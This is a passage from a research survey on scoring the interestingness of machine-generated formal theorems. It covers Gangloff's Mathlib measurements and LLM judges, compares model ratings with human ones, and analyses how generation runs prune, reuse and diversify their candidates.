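Gangloff's score is the weighted sum of measurements described in the previous section. He fits the weights separately for each label and tests them on files he left out of the fitting. Fifteen of the measurements are available as soon as a theorem has a proof. Others, such as the number of later proofs that use the theorem, become available only over time.

Gangloff judges each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen singled-out theorem above a randomly chosen other one. Suppose two main results score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary lemmas score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The main result scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. He compares theorems only within a subfield, such as algebra or topology, and averages over the subfields.

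AUROC does not account for how rare main results are. They make up about 1.4% of the collection, so a filter with a high AUROC can still keep mostly ordinary lemmas.

For comparison, Gangloff asked a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to rate each theorem from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark). He hid the theorem's name because it might reveal how well known the theorem is. As the score, he used the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, rather than the single digit it wrote. For example, 60% on 3 and 40% on 4 gives 3.4. Averaging avoids most of the ties that whole-number scores would produce.

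### What predicts the choices

| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof/statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Layers of results beneath the theorem | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All 15 measurements available at proof time | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| The 15 measurements and the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

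The ratio ranks theorems much better than chance, but counting the layers of earlier results a theorem builds on works better, and the combination beats every single measurement. Measurements of the proof alone identify main results better than measurements of the statement (0.756 against 0.674), but for curated lists the statement measurements do better (0.800 against 0.744).

The comparison in the table favors the measurements, because they include the proof and the judge saw only the statement. Gangloff therefore also showed the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems. On that subset, the judge scored 0.761, 0.820 and 0.794 on the three labels, and the measurements scored 0.748, 0.775 and 0.812. The only difference too large to explain by chance is the judge's lead on curated lists, which Gangloff attributes to the judge's knowledge of the canon. Combining the measurements with the judge's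 scores still raised AUROC by 0.014 to 0.041 over the judge alone.

A larger judge, Llama-3.1-70B, ranked the theorems in nearly the same order. Both models date from 2024, so the link between their rankings and the measurements may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

The results also bear on three of the scores from the previous section:

Adding later use to the 15 measurements changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. It maps 8.4 million references between Mathlib's entries and finds that Lean inserted 74% of them automatically. The second most cited entry, with 69,580 citations, states that everything equals itself, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a standard result about remainders, is not in the top 100. Gangloff counts only uses by handwritten entries, which removes some of this noise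 but leaves convenience lemmas with high counts.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 attempted 8,539 theorems 32 times each. It proved 8.2% of the singled-out theorems at least once, compared with 17.5% of similar theorems that nobody had singled out and 38.1% of theorems picked at random. Singled-out theorems are clearly harder, but difficulty alone distinguished them from similar theorems with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56. The prover never solved most theorems in either group, so most pairs are ties, and the two success rates alone imply an AUROC of about 0.55. Adding difficulty to the other measurements raised the AUROC by about 0.01.

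**Surprise.** Gangloff measured how improbable a statement's wording is under a language model, whereas Bengio and Malkin's notion of surprise concerns whether the statement is true. In about 70% of pairs, the listed or named theorem has less surprising wording than the other theorem. For main results, there is almost no difference. Rewarding unusual wording would therefore steer a generator away from the theorems people list and name.

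### How much taste is shared

The three groups of people might value different things. To test this, Gangloff fitted one shared set of weights and a small correction for each label. He then measured how much of each label's signal the shared weights keep:

share = (AUROC with shared weights − ½) / (AUROC with the label's own weights − ½)

The ratio for main results is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%, compared with 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. The shared weights give higher scores to theorems with long proofs relative to their statements, a deep chain of earlier results, proofs that draw on several subfields, explicit hypotheses, and statements unlike earlier ones.

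Only the signs of these weights are very informative. The number of layers beneath a theorem and the size of its fully expanded proof are strongly correlated. The fit puts nearly all the weight on the number of layers, but a different sample of files might divide it differently. One sign also contradicts the paper's text, which says that the weights lower the score of a theorem that resembles the results its proof uses. The weight listed for dissimilarity to those results is negative, which instead lowers the score of a theorem that differs from them.

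Preferences did not detectably differ between subfields. For example, weights fitted only to algebra ranked algebra theorems slightly worse than weights fitted to everything, because they were fitted to fewer examples. Preferences do differ between individual authors. Gangloff split the papers of 500 prolific authors in half and estimated each author's departure from the common weights from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. These individual preferences are stable but small, and using an author's own weights improved the AUROC by only 0.008.

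### Other libraries and ordinary papers

All three labels come from one community, which may have learned to value the same things. Gangloff therefore applied Mathlib's weights, unchanged, to Metamath and HOL Light, two older formal libraries that other communities built. Only five measurements exist in all three libraries: statement length, number of hypotheses, the ratio, the number of layers and the variety of areas. The table compares Mathlib's weights with weights fitted to each library using the same five measurements.

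| Theorems to pick out | Mathlib's weights | The library's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath, list of 100 famous theorems | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath, named after a person | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath, cited from a textbook | 0.547 | 0.580 |
| Metamath, other names | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, list of 100 famous theorems | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 0.749 | 0.715 |
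| HOL Light, other names | 0.536 | 0.741 |

The weights carry over to famous theorems and those named after a person, but not to theorems with other names, which in Metamath are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law. People name these laws because they use them constantly, but a score that favours long, deep proofs ranks them below average. The HOL Light figures are rough because its list contributes only 27 theorems.

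The measurements do much worse on ordinary papers. Gangloff extracted 384,000 results from 20,144 arXiv papers and tried to predict which ones appeared in the introduction. Measurements of the statement reached 0.529, barely above chance, and measurements of the proof reached 0.626. The judge reached 0.669 from the statement alone. Most dependencies in informal proofs are unstated, so the most useful measurements are missing. The task is also harder, because a paper's main theorem is compared with other selected results in the same paper rather than with every lemma in a subfield.

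Gangloff also checked whether the models were just recalling famous papers. Recall would have lowered the AUROC on papers posted after the models' release, but on 1,418 such papers it rose from 0.674 to 0.702 for the judge and from 0.526 to 0.590 for the measurements. The older sources were often incomplete, which probably explains the rise.

The measurements and the judge could also predict later choices. When trained on Mathlib's curated lists as they stood at four past dates, the measurements ranked later additions with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for the judge. Most of the additions were classical theorems, so the task was largely to predict which known results the editors would add next. Predicting which results later papers cite by number was harder. The measurements reached 0.569 and the judge 0.591, both below the 0.625 obtained from knowing only whether a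 result was a theorem or a lemma and whether it was stated in the introduction.

### Definitions

Mathlib's files also list their main definitions, 2,735 out of 43,306. For these, the picture is almost the reverse:

| Score | AUROC for main definitions |
|---|---|
| Measurements available when the definition is written | 0.609 |
| Later use | 0.677 |
| Judge | 0.549 |
| Weights learned from theorems, later use included | 0.522 |
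| The same measurements, weights learned from definitions | 0.682 |

Later use has a weight of 0.02 in the model fitted to theorems and 0.69, the largest weight, in the model fitted to definitions. People value a theorem for what it establishes and a definition for the theorems it makes possible, which don't exist yet when someone first writes the definition.

Gangloff also tested whether a definition's form predicts its later use. He took 7,577 definitions from July 2024 and predicted which would be among the 10% most used in the current library. Once he accounted for how much people already used each definition in 2024, the other measurements did not improve the predictions. He suggests that a program keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by the results they lead to. A filter that must decide immediately is therefore poorly suited to definitions.

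### Choosing among close variants

A generator usually has to choose between many versions of the same fact, which is harder than ranking a major theorem above an unrelated lemma. To test this choice, Gangloff had a language model write four types of "dull" variants of theorems that people had singled out. The examples here are invented variations on the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even.

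| Type | Example | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | If a is even, then a + 4 is even | 51% |
| Weakening | The sum of two even numbers is even or divisible by 3 | 48% |
| Generalisation | The sum of two multiples of k is a multiple of k | 25% |
| Trivial variant | If a and b are even, then a + b + 0 is even | 58% |

Lean discarded the variants that didn't compile and those that were definitionally equal to the original. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then had eight attempts to prove each remaining variant, with the original theorem as a hint. This left 1,467 groups. Each contains an original and its proved variants, typically six candidates. A score succeeds on a group if it ranks the original first.

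| Score | All groups | Without trivial variants |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21% | 26% |
| Weights fitted to main results | 28% | 37% |
| Judge | 34% | 45% |
| Weights fitted to tell originals from variants | 55% | 62% |
| The same, without the surrounding text | 33% | – |

Almost all of the 62% success rate comes from one kind of measurement, the improbability of a statement given the text before it in the file. A Mathlib author writes that text to lead up to the theorem, so a language model gives the theorem a higher probability than its variants. The text therefore leaks which version the author kept. Without it, success over all groups falls from 55% to 33%, compared with 21% for chance and 34% for the judge. The 62% covers only the groups that exclude trivial variants, and Gangloff reports no figure for those groups without the preceding text.

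He confirmed the leak by pairing originals with real lemmas from the same file. The original was less surprising in 70% of pairs when he placed both after the text that precedes the original, and in 54% when each followed its own preceding text.

Even the gain from 21% to 33% seems to come from patterns in how the model wrote the variants. Gangloff refitted the weights with one type of variant left out, and without the measurements that reveal how a variant was built. He then used them to compare originals with variants of the missing type. The original scored higher in 55% of pairs for weakenings, 56% for generalisations and only 16% for specialisations, where chance is 50%. The weights reflected patterns such as specialisations taking fewer arguments, and little about why people prefer the original.

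This seriously limits the scores' use with a generator like LeanConjecturer, which produced 412 candidates from a file containing one theorem. A score might show that the file's subject deserves attention, but it has not been shown to pick the best few of the 412. Including the surrounding text would probably make the scores less useful, because a seed file's text leads up to the seed theorem, so the candidates closest to that theorem, which is already in the library, would look the least surprising. Gangloff suggests comparing variants by what each one helps to prove.

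### Asking people directly

Gangloff inferred people's interests from their choices, whereas Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked people for ratings and compared them with those of 12 language models. They recruited 63 people online who enjoyed mathematics and gave each person ten problems, mostly taken or adapted from American school competitions. Participants thought about each problem for at least a minute, then rated how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. The models received nearly the same instructions, and most gave 20 ratings per problem.

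For each model, Mishra and colleagues computed R², the square of the correlation between its average ratings and people's, which is 1 when one set of averages predicts the other perfectly. The models' R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. The average R² between two random halves of the human group was 0.72, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But there were only 18 problems, ranging from "What is 28 + 13?" to a system of equations, which makes agreement easier than it would be among research theorems.

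The models did worse at reproducing people's disagreements. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, a model's ratings would have to move to match the spread of human ratings for the same problem. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points. Single models' distance from the human ratings ranged from 12.4 to 21.9 points, because their ratings cluster together. Combining four models reduced it to 9.07, and the result was similar on held-out problems.

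People also separated interest from difficulty more than the models did. The R² between a person's interest and difficulty ratings averaged 0.47, but for four reasoning models it was between 0.90 and 0.96. A generator that used one of these models as its judge would largely select for apparent difficulty.

Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They most often found a problem interesting because it had a simple, elegant statement, an elegant solution, or a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques. The last reason conflicts with the weights fitted to Mathlib, which favour theorems that rest on many layers of earlier results. Competitors were judging puzzles to solve, whereas Mathlib's contributors were choosing results to build on, so a score fitted to one group's choices may not predict the other's.

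The most relevant test for a theorem generator used problems written by models. Three models produced 90 competition problems, and 30 new participants rated 24 of the valid ones without knowing where they came from. The best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings (R² of about 0.11). Models that agreed well with people on human-written problems did not reliably do so on these. Some of the drop may come from the narrower range of the new problems, none of which was as dull as 28 + 13, but agreement on human-written problems is still weak evidence of how well a model will sort machine-written ones.

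Two other studies compare model judges with experts. In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026), a mathematician and a model rated the same 15 machine-written conjectures, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.60. With so few conjectures, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.85. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas, though not specifically in mathematics. No model's correlation with the experts exceeded 0.35. The models rated almost everything as acceptable, while the experts marked weak ideas harshly. Telling the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

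### Is being singled out the same as being interesting?

Gangloff accepts that whether mathematicians cite, name or teach a theorem is an imperfect measure of how interesting it is. A famous author's theorem gets cited and named more often than an equally good one by someone unknown. A curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach, and many papers may cite a technical lemma that nobody finds interesting. People can also overlook an interesting theorem in a long paper.

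Gangloff gives three replies. First, these distortions affect different labels. Fame influences names and citations, and teaching influences curricula, but neither decides which main results a Mathlib file lists. A pattern found in all three labels is therefore unlikely to come from a single distortion. Second, the measurements don't include who proved a theorem or when, and Gangloff hides the theorem's name from the language models. Fame then mostly adds noise, which would make the reported AUROCs too low rather than too high. Third, the alternative, surveying mathematicians, yields small samples of answers to a question the researcher chose.

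The first two arguments are reasonable, but they don't address a bias that all three labels share. An obvious candidate is a preference for theorems whose proofs need long chains of lemmas. Contributors to Mathlib have mostly formalized classical mathematics up to early graduate level, where the important theorems tend to have such proofs. A short, surprising observation of the kind the olympiad competitors liked could be just as interesting but score badly. The transfer to Metamath and HOL Light doesn't rule out this bias, because the results that transferred are also classical theorems.

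Surveys can collect mathematicians' reasons for finding a theorem interesting, which their choices don't reveal. Quaresma and colleagues planned a survey that asks experts to describe a time they called a geometry theorem interesting and to give at least five adjectives explaining why. According to Gangloff, the survey's 2026 analysis identified six dimensions: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. Gangloff's own measurements come closest to conceptual depth. None measures beauty or history, although he proposes adding whether a theorem settles a known problem and how long that problem had been open.

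## Pruning candidates by score during a run

Inference-time pruning discards low-scoring candidates while the system runs, without retraining the model. Interestingness scores are poor at choosing between close variants, but they rank ordinary theorems well above chance, so the system can use them to decide what to work on next. Pruning can reduce the compute a run needs by a factor of hundreds, but it also loses many good theorems because the scores are only moderately accurate.

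### What pruning saves

Suppose a run starts from 10 seeds, a model writes 10 candidates from each, and the prover proves half of the candidates. If every proved theorem becomes a seed, the first round's 100 candidates give 50 new seeds, and the number of candidates grows fivefold each round. If only the 10 highest-scoring proved theorems become seeds, every round has 100 candidates.

| Round | Candidates without pruning | Candidates when the best 10 become seeds |
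|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 4 | 12,500 | 100 |
| 5 | 62,500 | 100 |
| Total | 78,100 | 500 |

In general, if a run has s seeds, the model writes b candidates per seed and the prover proves a share p of them, the total over R rounds without pruning is

total = s · b · ((bp)ᴿ − 1) / (bp − 1)

The growth factor bp is the number of proved theorems per seed, which is 5 here. Generators can write far more than 10 candidates at a time. For example, Liu and colleagues' MathlibLemma prompt requires at least 100 lemmas per file. With b = 100 and half of the candidates proved, five rounds would produce about 6.4 billion candidates without pruning and 5,000 with it.

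How much money pruning saves depends on the price of a proof attempt. Liu and colleagues spent about $700 on 9,148 statements, about 8 cents each. At that price, attempting all 78,100 candidates in the table would cost about $6,000, and attempting only the 500 left after pruning would cost about $40. Hard problems cost far more. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that their agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per candidate, the unpruned run would cost $23 million and the pruned run $150,000.

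The pruned run uses less compute because it generates fewer candidates, but that doesn't make it more efficient. Suppose 2% of proved theorems are worth keeping, whichever seeds they came from. The unpruned run proves 39,050 theorems, of which 781 are worth keeping, and the pruned run proves 250, of which five are. Both yield one such theorem per 100 candidates. Choosing the best theorems as seeds improves that rate only if they lead to better candidates than ordinary seeds.

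### How many good theorems survive

To see how many good theorems a filter loses, suppose that 2% of proved theorems are good and that the run keeps the 10% with the highest scores. Suppose the score has an AUROC of 0.78, meaning that it ranks a good theorem above an ordinary one in 78% of pairs. Assume also that the scores of good and ordinary theorems follow normal distributions with the same spread but different means.

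Let d be the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. The difference between two independent scores has a spread √2 times as large as that of one score, so

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Since Φ(0.772) = 0.78, d is 0.772 × √2, or about 1.09. The cut-off t, measured from the average of the ordinary theorems, has to let through 10% of everything:

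0.02 · [1 − Φ(t − d)] + 0.98 · [1 − Φ(t)] = 0.10

The solution is t ≈ 1.32. About 41% of the good theorems and 9.4% of the ordinary ones score above it. Out of 10,000 theorems, the run keeps 82 of the 200 good ones and 918 ordinary ones, so good theorems make up about 8% of what it keeps. The table repeats the calculation for other cut-offs.

| Share kept | Theorems kept | Good ones among them | Share of good theorems that survive | Share of kept theorems that are good |
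|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 19 | 10% | 19% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 82 | 41% | 8% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 118 | 59% | 6% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 172 | 86% | 3% |

Even the strictest filter in the table keeps four ordinary theorems for every good one. The run in the previous example keeps 10 of 50 proved theorems, or 20%, so a good theorem has about a 59% chance of surviving a round. The losses compound if good results depend on one another. If a result in round five depends on one particular good theorem from each of the four earlier rounds, the chance that all four survive is 0.59⁴, or about 12%.

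Gangloff measured an AUROC of about 0.78 for the main results of Mathlib files, which is probably too optimistic for a run that starts from a single file. When he paired theorems that people had singled out with real lemmas from the same file, mostly of similar size, his combined measurements ranked the singled-out theorem higher in only 59% to 62% of pairs, and the language-model judge did so in 65%. With an AUROC of 0.60, a filter that keeps the top 10% of candidates retains about 18% of the good theorems, not much better than the 10% that random choice would retain.

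Machine-written theorems may also be worse on average than the theorems in Mathlib. If only 0.2% are good, pruning by a score with an AUROC of 0.78 still keeps about 42% of the good ones, but they make up less than 1% of the theorems kept.

The bell curves matter most for strict filters, which keep only the very top of the ranking. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, so a score with a higher AUROC can be worse at the top. Gangloff cites a 2024 study by Gu and Krenn on predicting which research ideas experts find interesting. GPT-4o reached an AUROC of about 0.67, against 0.64 for a model trained on the experts' ratings, but the trained model was more precise at the top of its ranking. Anyone choosing a score for pruning should therefore measure how many good theorems it ranks within the share the run will keep, such as the top 10%.

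### Scoring before or after the proof

A system can score a candidate as soon as it has the statement, so it doesn't have to try to prove the ones it rejects. If it waits for the proof, it can also use the proof's length, the number of layers of earlier results it depends on, and the fields it draws on. The table uses Gangloff's AUROCs for identifying main results and, as before, assumes that 2% of theorems are good and the top 10% are kept.

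| Score | Needs a proof? | AUROC | Share of good theorems that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the statement | No | 0.674 | 25% |
| Judge shown only the statement | No | 0.759 | 37% |
| Measurements of the proof | Yes | 0.756 | 37% |
| All 15 measurements | Yes | 0.783 | 42% |
| All 15 measurements and the judge | Yes | 0.813 | 47% |

Pruning with a judge that reads only a theorem's statement keeps as many good theorems as pruning by measurements of its proof. Showing the judge the proof as well raised its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05 on each of Gangloff's three labels, a modest gain given that it requires proving every candidate.

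However, Gangloff measured these figures on true theorems, and a candidate without a proof may be false. False statements can look more interesting than true ones because they claim more. For example, the statement that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n is short and surprising. It holds for every n up to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41². A system that ranks unproved statements by interest alone will use much of its compute budget on false ones.

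One remedy is to multiply a statement's interest by the estimated chance of proving it. A candidate with an interest of 0.9 and a 2% chance of proof has an expected value of 0.018, while one with an interest of 0.5 and a 60% chance has an expected value of 0.3, so the less interesting statement should go to the prover first. A run that uses only this rule will attempt only safe statements, so an operator may want to reserve part of the budget for ambitious ones.

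Li and Zhang pruned candidates before proving them when they produced the unpublished theorems for their experiment. In each run, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol for six distinct proposals that connected one paper with at least one of four related papers. For each proposal, the model had to state a precise theorem or counterexample, identify the closest known results, outline a proof, name the main risk and test at least one boundary case. It then chose at most three finalists, which left 27 proposals after nine runs. Having to work out each proposal made the model do some mathematics before ranking them, but the same model wrote and chose the proposals, so any blind spot in its judgment affected both steps.

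A system can also score candidates both before and after trying to prove them. In the example with 100 candidates per round, it could send only the 40 best statements to the prover, obtain about 20 proofs and keep the 10 best theorems. Five rounds would then need 200 proof attempts instead of 500. By the same calculation as before, the 40 statements include 64% of the good candidates if the system scores with measurements of the statement, and 76% if it uses the judge. The number of good theorems proved per 100 attempts rises from 1 to 1.6 or 1.9, respectively. Unlike the gain from choosing seeds, this improvement doesn't depend on good theorems having good descendants.

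### Thresholds, fixed numbers and quotas

A fixed threshold keeps every theorem that scores above a set value. The value means the same thing in every round, but the number of survivors can vary widely. Each seed in the example leads to five proved theorems. If 20% of those pass, each seed produces one new seed on average and the run stays the same size. If 30% pass, the number of seeds grows by half each round, and five rounds need about 1,320 candidates. If 10% pass, the number of seeds halves each round, and the run ends after about 190 candidates.

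Some scores also change meaning during the run, such as difficulty scores, which fall whenever the prover improves. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) presents Minimo, an agent that learns to pose problems and prove them at the same time. It aims for problems that are hard for its current prover but still provable. A threshold fixed at the start would reject almost everything once the prover had improved, so it has to change during the run.

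Keeping the best k theorems of each round makes the amount of computation predictable, which is why the example used this rule. But it also keeps k theorems from a round with no good ones, and discards strong theorems from a round with more than k good ones. A limit of at most k, such as Li and Zhang's limit of three finalists, avoids keeping weak theorems just to reach k.

Quotas divide the places among groups before the candidates are ranked. The groups can be topics, so that algebra candidates are ranked only against each other, or levels of difficulty. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* uses stratified sampling, sorting candidates into groups by how hard they are to prove and drawing some from each. Without it, the loop would end up with mostly short, easy proofs, because a prover finishes those most often.

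Quotas work badly when there are more groups than places. Gangloff counts 32 subfields in Mathlib, so a run that keeps 10 theorems per round would have to rotate between subfields to cover them all. A quota also reserves places for a topic that has produced nothing worthwhile, unless the operator adds a minimum score.

A run can also choose seeds at random, favoring those with higher scores, as the player in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* does. The average seed is then worse, but a good theorem with a mediocre score can still be chosen. That seems a sensible trade when the score misses half of the good theorems.

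### What happens to a pruned theorem

Pruning can mean deleting a theorem, or only barring it from seeding new candidates while still letting later proofs cite it. The example run proves 250 theorems in five rounds, chooses 50 of them as seeds, and can keep the other 200 in its library with almost no overhead. The unpruned run's 39,050 theorems also take little storage, but finding useful lemmas gets harder for the prover as the library grows.

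Lean rejects a proof that cites a theorem no longer in the library, so the system has to check what depends on a theorem before deleting it. The generator may also write a deleted statement again in a later round, and the system will then have to re-prove it. Keeping a list of deleted statements, even without their proofs, avoids the repeated work.

The agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) starts from axioms and inference rules alone. It alternates between searching for proofs and extracting useful theorems, which it uses as lemmas in the next search. It found tens of thousands of theorems but added only 38 to its library, with 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 added in successive generations. Each library entry stores a proof in basic steps, so a program can replace any lemma in a later proof with those steps. A system that does this can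 delete a lemma without invalidating later proofs, but the expanded proofs may be much longer.

The system can promote a barred theorem to a seed if later proofs cite it often, in line with Gangloff's suggestion to judge new definitions by their use.

### Pruning by the proof/statement ratio

According to Gangloff, *Learning to Discover Interesting Mathematics* (Patel, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof/statement ratio as its only criterion of interest. The researchers check the ratio against compression, which is how much a theorem lets the library shrink. Compression depends on later proofs, which don't exist yet during a run, so if the two measures agree, a system can use the ratio instead. In Gangloff's own tests, however, the number of layers of earlier results beneath a theorem matched people's choices better than the ratio did.

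Patel and colleagues also note that the ratio doesn't capture connections between distant fields, which mathematicians often value. Two theorems with 20-token statements and 200-token proofs both have a ratio of 10, even if one stays inside algebra and the other links algebra to probability.

Gangloff tried to fix this by adding the distance between the fields a theorem draws on. He measured distance by how rarely Mathlib uses two fields together, and separately by how rarely arXiv papers are listed under both. Adding either measure to his others barely changed the AUROC, by between −0.006 and +0.004. On its own, distance reached an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.65, and part of that came from its correlation with the number of fields involved.

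The test may have missed the most valuable connections. When a theorem links two distant fields and others build on it, the fields start to appear together often, so they look close in today's library. A fair test would need the date of each connection, so that the first one between two fields counts as distant. The two measures of distance also had a correlation of only 0.20, so it isn't clear that either one measures what mathematicians mean by "distant".

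### Long computations that win on the ratio

A filter applied round after round does more than sort a fixed set of theorems. It changes what the generator writes next, because the generator starts from whatever scored well, so any weakness in the score gets worse as the run goes on. Gangloff points out that a routine computation can combine a short statement with a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. The following statements are a simple example:

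```lean
theorem pow_mod_7 (n : ℕ) : n ^ 6 % 7 = 0 ∨ n ^ 6 % 7 = 1 := by sorry
theorem pow_mod_101 (n : ℕ) : n ^ 100 % 101 = 0 ∨ n ^ 100 % 101 = 1 := by sorry
```

Both follow from Fermat's little theorem, which implies that for any prime p, nᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by p. A prover that doesn't use this can check every possible remainder of n separately. Suppose each case takes 30 tokens, and the general theorem takes 30 tokens to state and 240 to prove.

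| Theorem | Statement | Proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder on division by 7 | 20 | 7 × 30 = 210 | 10.5 |
| Remainder on division by 101 | 20 | 101 × 30 = 3,030 | 151.5 |
| The general theorem | 30 | 240 | 8 |

The general theorem ranks last, even though it makes the others unnecessary. There is one such special case for every prime, and larger primes give higher ratios, so a run that prunes by ratio can keep producing them indefinitely. The average ratio of the survivors would rise from round to round, but their statements would differ only in the numbers and their proofs would consist of many nearly identical blocks.

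Shortening each proof before computing the ratio catches many of these cases. *Par for the Proof* (2026) describes a way to do this under a fixed spending limit. A language model proposes new proofs and edits, an ordinary program tries many small rewrites, and Lean measures every version. Lean also counts the tokens. The count depends on notation defined in the file's imports, so a count made outside Lean is only approximate.

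The method also tracks heartbeats, Lean's measure of how much computation a proof uses. A single tactic that checks all 101 cases makes the proof short but doesn't reduce the computation, so a theorem with a short proof and a very high heartbeat count is probably a brute-force check.

Machine proofs are too long by varying factors, which distorts the ranking, so they need to be shortened. If the factor were the same for every proof, the ranking would not change. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) starts from the intuition that AI-generated proofs are unnaturally large, but it also cites the finding that more than a third of the proofs by the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than Mathlib's own.

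### Dull lemmas that later theorems need

Gangloff gives the example of a reformulation that adds no new fact but shortens many proofs. Its ratio is low because its proof usually takes a few steps, and a judge will probably find it routine. Scores fitted to human choices don't solve the problem, since people rarely single out such lemmas either. A filter that kept only main results would delete the lemmas that their proofs cite.

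The same is true of what Mathlib accepts. *ProofJudge* (2026) describes the standards that Mathlib's reviewers apply. The most important is whether a proof breaks down into reusable pieces that extend the library, and proofs by language models often don't meet it. Pruning by ratio makes this worse, because splitting a long proof into lemmas lowers the main theorem's ratio and adds several theorems with low ratios.

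Deleting a useful lemma raises the scores of later theorems. Suppose a theorem has a 20-token statement and a 100-token proof that cites the lemma. Without the lemma, the prover has to include its argument, which adds 40 tokens and raises the ratio of proof length to statement length from 5 to 7. An operator who watches only the scores will think the run is improving, even though the proofs are getting longer and repeating the same intermediate steps, and the prover is succeeding less often. Expanding every cited lemma before measuring, as Aksenov and colleagues suggest, removes the false gain, but the prover still lacks the lemma.

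If the system keeps low-scoring theorems but doesn't use them as seeds, later proofs can still cite them. The system can also look directly for lemmas that shorten proofs. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) counts a formula as a valuable lemma if its proof strongly compresses a set of proofs that the program has already generated. For example, if the same 30-step argument appears in 12 proofs, the copies take 360 steps in total. Storing the argument once as a lemma and citing it in each proof takes 30 + 12 = 42 steps, which saves 318.

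The system in that paper generates theorems from axioms without a goal. It reached 554 known theorems easily and proved another 180 with two new techniques, including lemma extraction. The total does not show how many of the 180 proofs depended on extracted lemmas. Still, lemma extraction works on existing proofs, so a run can apply it at the end of each round without waiting to see which lemmas later theorems use.

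### Convergence on one topic

Typical proof length varies by field, so a raw ratio favours some fields over others. Suppose a run starts with five seeds in topology and five in number theory, every candidate stays in the field of its seed, and topology theorems are four times as likely to pass the filter. The number of topology candidates per number theory candidate then quadruples each round.

| After round | Topology | Number theory | Entropy of the mix |
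|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 0.11 |

With 10 places per round, number theory will probably have none by the third round. It can't return after that, because no number theory seeds are left to generate new candidates. The entropy column measures variety among the survivors in the same way that Gangloff measures it for the fields a proof draws on. An operator who computes entropy after each round will see the collapse early.

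Gangloff uses percentiles within each field, which avoid this bias. During a run, the system should compare each candidate with Mathlib's theorems in the same field. If it compares candidates only with one another, the best of a weak batch will always be in a high percentile.

Percentiles don't prevent a run from converging on a single fact. Variants of a theorem have similar proofs and therefore similar scores, so if one seed has ten variants with ratios between 18 and 20 and the best theorem from any other seed has a ratio of 15, the ten variants take all ten places. Gangloff's weights for main results can also favour the wrong variants, because they depend heavily on statement length. Length helps to separate major theorems from small lemmas across the library, but among variants of one theorem, weakenings and generalisations tend to be longer than the original.

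The simplest way to keep one seed's variants from filling all ten places is to limit the number of survivors per seed. With at most two per seed, the ten survivors come from at least five seeds, and the system can choose among each seed's variants by testing which ones help to prove the most other statements. The limit has to apply to earlier ancestors as well as parents, since five seeds in round three may all descend from one theorem in round one.

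## Feeding proved theorems back into the next round

A theorem that survives pruning can serve in the next round as text for a language model to read, a lemma for the prover to cite, or a training example for a model. The kernel has checked every theorem, so false results don't build up. But the theorems can become less valuable with each round, because each one inherits the oddities of the round before.

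### Three ways to reuse a theorem

Suppose a run has proved in 20 lines that the union of two semi-open sets is semi-open. The simplest way to reuse the theorem is to paste its statement and proof into the model's prompt. The model can then avoid repeating the statement, write a similar one, and imitate the method of the proof. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose weights the operator can't change. However, the model has to reread the text on every call, and the benefit ends when the text leaves the prompt.

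If the operator adds the theorem to the Lean file as a lemma, later proofs can cite it in one line instead of repeating the 20 lines. Storing the lemma takes almost no space, but each one gives the prover more options to search through.

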